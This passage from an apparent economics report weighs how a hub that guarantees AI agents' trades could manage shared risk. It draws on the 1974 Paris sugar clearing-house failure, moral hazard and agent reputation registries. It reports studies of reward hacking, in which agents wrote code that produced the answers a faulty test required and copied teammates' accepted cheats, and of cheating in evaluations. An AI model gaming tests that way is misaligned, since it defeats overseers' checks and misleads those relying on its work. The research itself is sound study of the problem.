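More than 80% of deployments depend on models from three companies, according to Trout and colleagues, so shared flaws are a realistic danger. Agents can also learn bad behaviour from each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was faulty and rejected correct code. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the faulty test, or it could break its instructions by writing code to produce the answer the test required.

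When agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. When an AI reviewer checked the work, it rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

Vaid also set up 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the next round to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12%.

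Agents also cheated without seeing others do it. When Vaid told agents working alone that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. A hub that automatically paid for any work that passed a test might therefore cause failures at many deployers that had never dealt with one another, because it applied the same rule to all of them.

These experiments show that agents' failures can be linked, but not how strongly they would be linked at a hub. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. Agents from competing firms would seldom read one another's code. The effect also faded in some settings. When a new agent had only the written notes of an agent that had seen an accepted cheat, it cheated in 39% of cases, not much more than the 32% when the notes' writer had seen an empty record. In the networks, no agent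 cheated on a second problem.

### Mixed models, caps and reinsurance

A hub can reduce the risk of joint failure by insuring deployers that use different models. Suppose the 100 deployers are split evenly among four models, and each model independently has a 1% chance a year of a flaw that makes all its users fail. One flaw would then cost $250,000 instead of $1 million. A $250,000 fund would be too small only if two or more models failed in the same year, which has a probability of about 0.06%. The hub could adapt Cover 2 to models instead of members by keeping enough to cover the failure of the two models with the most money at risk.

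Vaid's results partly support mixing models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But every OpenAI model in the study and two open models became more likely to cheat after seeing one, so a hub that used several of these would have gained less from mixing them than if they failed independently. Vaid also cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. A hub would have to test which models fail together, and repeat the tests whenever a model changes.

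Caps are more dependable because they do not require the hub to know how failures are linked. The hub could limit how much work it insures on any one model, though once it reached the limit it would turn away even careful deployers for choosing a popular model. It could also cap its total payout for one event and tell customers in advance. Customers would still bear the rest of the loss, but they could buy other cover or keep a backup.

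Reinsurance, the insurance that insurers buy, could cover losses above the fund. In the example with one shared flaw, the expected claim above $40,000 is $9,600 a year, or $96 for each deployer. A large reinsurer might charge only a few times that, because it can use the same capital to insure against storms and earthquakes, which are unrelated to flaws in AI models. Investors in a catastrophe bond must put up the full $960,000 in advance. If they wanted 10% a year for taking the risk, the cover would cost $96,000 a year, or $960 for each deployer.

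A hub may have difficulty finding a reinsurer that will accept this risk. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses caused by the failure of a model provider, which they class as uninsurable for now. With that exclusion, a hub's reinsurance would cover separate failures that happen to come together among its deployers, but not failures caused by a flaw in the model they share, for which the hub most needs help. Cover can also become scarce after a disaster. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, aircraft stayed on the ground and building projects stopped for lack of terrorism insurance. A hub should therefore set its limit for each model according to the money it has and the cover it has already bought.

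## The Paris sugar clearing house in 1974: who checks the counterparty

Nasdaq Clearing let one member's position grow too large and survived by using the other members' money. The Caisse de Liquidation des Affaires en Marchandises made a similar mistake in Paris in 1974 and failed. It cleared every trade on the Paris Commodity Exchange, where 35 brokers traded for about 1,500 clients. Novation made the Caisse the counterparty to every contract, so a broker selling sugar futures had little reason to ask who was buying them. The Caisse was responsible for checking counterparties, as a hub would be if it guaranteed agents' trades.

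### A broker with 56% of the market

The price of sugar rose from 1,300 francs a ton in November 1973 to 8,100 a year later. Small investors bought futures in the hope of further rises, and about 600 of them used a broker called Maurice Nataf. Bignon and Vuillemey found in *The Failure of a Clearinghouse* (2017) that his share of the contracts open at the Caisse grew from 9% in January 1974 to 20% in April, 32% in October and 56% by 2 December. They worked from French government, chamber of commerce and central bank archives, which hold Nataf's margin records for his last three months and a handwritten book of his clients' finances.

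Over the year the Caisse raised initial margin from 140 to 800 francs a ton, which kept it at about 10% of the price, compared with 2% in London. But it charged every broker the same rate. Its rules allowed it to charge a particular broker more, but a confidential Bank of France report found that it had never done so. It also set no limit on the size of a broker's position.

Prices began to fall on 21 November. The exchange limited daily falls to 300 francs, and prices hit that limit seven times by 2 December. On those days, many clients who wanted to sell could not find a buyer. Some of Nataf's clients ran out of money, some had not known they could owe margin, and others stopped paying once they had sent an order to sell, even though nobody had bought their contracts. The same price fall caused no mass defaults in London or New York, where large, diversified institutions did much of the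 trading.

The Caisse held Nataf's margin account, so it could see his position growing, but it knew little about the clients who had to supply the cash. On 25 November his account was 2 million francs short. Late payments were common, and he had posted 74 million francs of initial margin, so waiting a day or two was reasonable. The Caisse waited a week, until the shortfall exceeded his initial margin and nothing remained to cover the cost of selling his contracts. While it waited, it broke its own rules by accepting new trades from him, nearly half of them purchases.

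Shareholders seem to have seen some danger earlier. Bignon and Vuillemey examined eight increases in margin during 1974. Five days after an increase, the Caisse's shares had risen on average 2.3% more than movements in the wider market would explain. Higher margin discourages trading and so reduces fees, which should have been bad news for shareholders if they thought the Caisse could not fail. The sample is small, though the result held under several other methods.

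### The bet on Article 22

The Caisse still had a way out. Sugar traders who had sold futures offered to take over Nataf's contracts at 6,217 francs a ton, the price on 2 December. Accepting would have cost the Caisse 8.1 million francs, about a quarter of its market value of 31.8 million.

It refused, and relied instead on Article 22 of the market's rules. If an emergency such as a war stopped trading, this article settled all contracts at the average price of the previous 20 trading days, which was about 7,400 francs a ton. At that price Nataf would have been solvent and the Caisse would have lost nothing, because the sellers would have paid. The government suspended trading on 3 December with the Caisse's support. A Paris court approved the suspension, but an appeal court disagreed in February, and in June France's highest administrative court ruled it invalid. By then the price of sugar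 had fallen to 1,450 francs a ton.

Bignon and Vuillemey explain the refusal as risk-shifting. Shareholders in a limited company cannot lose more than their investment, so they may prefer a gamble in which others bear the worst losses. But their own figures suggest that this gamble was not easy to justify. Accepting the offer would have cost shareholders 8.1 million francs for certain, while losing in court would have cost them the full 31.8 million. Refusing was better for them only if they put the chance of winning above about 75%. The Caisse's president also had a personal interest, since his brokerage firm had a small bet on rising prices.

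The parties agreed on a final settlement in December 1975.

| Who paid | What they paid or gave up |
|---|---|
| The Caisse | All its assets |
| Banks and insurers that held its shares | Nearly everything, as they sold for 1 franc shares worth about 265 francs a year earlier |
| Small shareholders | More than half of that value, as they received 100 francs a share |
| Sugar and beet producers' associations | 15 million francs |
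| Brokers' associations | 28 million francs |
| Sellers of sugar futures | Much of their profit, as they settled at 6,017 francs when sugar cost about 1,500 |

The sellers had met their obligations but still did not receive full payment under the guarantee. A hub close to failure would have the same reason to be lenient with its largest deployer. Its rules should therefore set the time when a missed payment becomes a default, so that its managers cannot delay declaring one.

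### Why protected traders stop checking

Suppose the law firm from the earlier example has to pay $2,000 in advance for its translation. For $20 it can check the translation company's record, which cuts the chance of losing the money from 5% to 2%. Without a guarantee, the check reduces the firm's expected loss by $60, so it is worth the $20. If a hub refunds any loss in full, the firm gains nothing from the check and will skip it, although the check would have saved the hub an expected $60. This is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss.

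Let g be the share of a loss L that the hub covers, c the cost of a check, and d the amount by which the check lowers the chance of loss. The buyer checks only if

(1 − g) × d × L > c.

The law firm will therefore check as long as the hub covers less than two thirds of the loss.

A guarantee also affects who joins, through adverse selection. If the hub charges everyone the same, the riskiest deployers gain most from its protection, and the safest have a reason to trade elsewhere. Pirrong (2009), in *The Economics of Clearing in Derivatives Markets*, argued that clearing complex derivatives probably raises the costs of unequal information. Because dealers value such contracts professionally, he expected them to judge one another's risks better than a clearing house could, and to have stronger reasons to try. He also pointed out that Lehman and Bear Stearns failed mainly because of mortgage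 investments. A clearing house that clears a dealer's swaps may not see its mortgage investments.

A clearing house can see each member's whole position in its market, which traders cannot. The Caisse knew about all of Nataf's trades in that market, including those that a broker who sold sugar to Nataf would not have known about. The Paris case is weak evidence that clearing houses lack information, because the Caisse had the most important number, Nataf's total position, and did not act on it.

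Clearing houses can also refuse weak members. In Paris, the brokers' association set the entry standards, and its president ran the firm with the second-largest bet on rising sugar prices. The association required 1 million francs of capital, while Nataf's position was worth more than 500 million.

Another reply to Pirrong is that members who share losses will watch the clearing house, but sharing losses does little good if members cannot see where the risk is. Brokers had little reason to watch the Caisse, because it had no default fund of its own and no power to demand money from surviving brokers. Nasdaq's members did share losses, and Aas still built up his position.

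### A test with credit default swaps

If guarantees discourage checking, traders should care less about a counterparty's financial health when they expect to clear the trade. Du, Gadgil and colleagues tested this in *Counterparty Risk and Counterparty Choice in the Credit Default Swap Market* (2015), using confidential records of trades from 2010 to 2013. They estimated how buyers of credit default swaps chose among 14 large dealers, and measured each dealer's risk by the annual cost of insuring against its default.

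When no clearing house would take the contracts, buyers did check their dealers. In one set of trades, when the cost of insuring against a large dealer's default rose by one percentage point, its chance of being chosen fell by half a percentage point, from a usual 6% to 11%. Buyers were also about three percentage points less likely to choose a dealer that might fail together with the borrower they were insuring against. Prices hardly changed, so buyers avoided risky dealers instead of asking them for a discount.

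Du and colleagues compared uncleared swaps on companies in the main US index with swaps that the parties cleared soon after trading. They estimate that the same rise in a dealer's insurance cost reduced the odds of choosing that dealer by about 16% in uncleared trades and 11% in trades that were later cleared. This fits the theory, but the evidence is thin, because a difference this large would appear by chance about 6% of the time and the draft describes this part as work in progress. The published abstract of *Counterparty Risk and Counterparty Choice in the Credit Default Swap Market* reports that buyers avoid weak dealers when clearing is unavailable, but does not mention the comparison.

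The test may also understate the effect of a full guarantee. The parties usually waited until the following Friday to clear these trades, so buyers were still exposed to the dealer for a few days. On electronic platforms that clear trades immediately, buyers and sellers are mostly anonymous, so they cannot check each other.

Some of the checking may move to the point where a client chooses a member firm to clear through. Gadgil, Lumsdaine and Paddrik (2025), in *Clearing Markets and Client Clearing Services*, found that clients traded with more dealers once they adopted clearing, but favoured member firms with stronger credit when choosing among them. A small deployer that joined a hub through a larger firm would also have good reason to examine that firm.

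### How much agents check now

Moral hazard matters less if buyers were not checking their counterparties anyway. The ERC-8004 registry is supposed to help agents decide whom to trust. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* examined all the registry's identities and reviews on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

| Blockchain | Identities | With a valid description file and a service address | Reviewers flagged as fake | Rated agents left with no valid review once flagged ones are removed |
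|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 32,343 | 3% | 73.5% | 15.8% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 90,145 | 4% | 59.2% | 77.9% |
| Base | 50,985 | 15% | 90.6% | 86.8% |

Only about 7% of the identities therefore lead to something another agent could try to use. The flagged reviewers are wallets that seem to act together, probably because one person controls many of them. The registry stops owners from reviewing their own agents, but an owner can do so from another wallet. According to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, making or ruining a reputation costs a median of 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains. Scores also use different scales, so an agent cannot safely compare them.

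The researchers also collected data on x402 payments to registered agents. Reviewers can attach proof of payment, but the registry does not require it, and few reviews refer to a verifiable transaction. A separate registry for independent checks of agents' work was not yet running.

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft built a simulated market to test how agents choose between offers. Assistants bought for customers from agents that represented competing businesses. Every model tested strongly favoured the first offer it received, which made a quick reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a seller as better quality. Newer models may choose more carefully, but an agent that accepts the first offer is hardly checking the seller, so a guarantee would not make it much less careful.

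Skipping the check is often sensible, because the median x402 payment is one cent and almost any check would cost more than that. A check is worthwhile on a $2,000 job, and AI models may soon make checks cheap enough for agents to run on much smaller jobs. If so, a guarantee would discourage more checking than it does today.

### What a hub could check

Suppose inspecting a deployer properly costs $500 and the deployer has 1,000 customers. If each customer inspected it, they would spend $500,000 in total. A hub could inspect it once for $500, or 50 cents a customer. Pirrong's dealers were a few experts who traded with one another repeatedly, so they had less to gain from sharing this work.

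A hub would also know which reviewers had paid for a job, and could ignore reviews from anyone else. An owner could still hire its own agent through a second wallet and review it, since the money would come back to the owner. To prevent this, the hub would have to verify who owned both wallets or charge a fee large enough to make such reviews expensive.

Some differences between agents are already easy to see. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat, while every OpenAI model became more likely to cheat after seeing one. Suppose a hub insures the same number of jobs on each of five models, which cheat at the invented rates in the table. Each cheat costs the hub $100, and the hub charges $25 for every job, which is the average cost per job.

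| Model | Runs with cheating | Fee that would cover its own losses | Effect of the single fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | $1 | Pays $24 too much |
| B | 4% | $4 | Pays $21 too much |
| C | 10% | $10 | Pays $15 too much |
| D | 50% | $50 | Pays $25 too little |
| E | 60% | $60 | Pays $35 too little |

If deployers using the three safest models left, the hub would be insuring only the two worst models and would have to raise its fee to $55 to break even. Risk-based collateral, as in the Agentic Risk Standard, would partly solve this problem, but only if the hub's estimates distinguished between models.

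A hub would have to estimate such rates from tests. Cheating may be rarer in ordinary paid work, and many instances of it there would cause no loss. But a hub that ignored large differences between models would repeat the Caisse's mistake of charging everyone the same rate.

Testing a model is a better check than judging it by its general ability. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability tests. According to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, the institute found no link between how capable a model was and how often it cheated, and its researchers attribute the differences in cheating to training. A hub would also have to confirm which model was running each job, since a deployer could name the safest model and use a cheaper one.

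How much of a loss the hub should cover depends on who can best check the seller. For a one-cent query, full cover is harmless because the buyer would not have checked anyway. For specialist work, the buyer may know more than the hub, as Pirrong's dealers did, so the buyer should keep part of the risk. If the hub covered half of the law firm's $2,000, the $20 check would still save the firm an expected $30.
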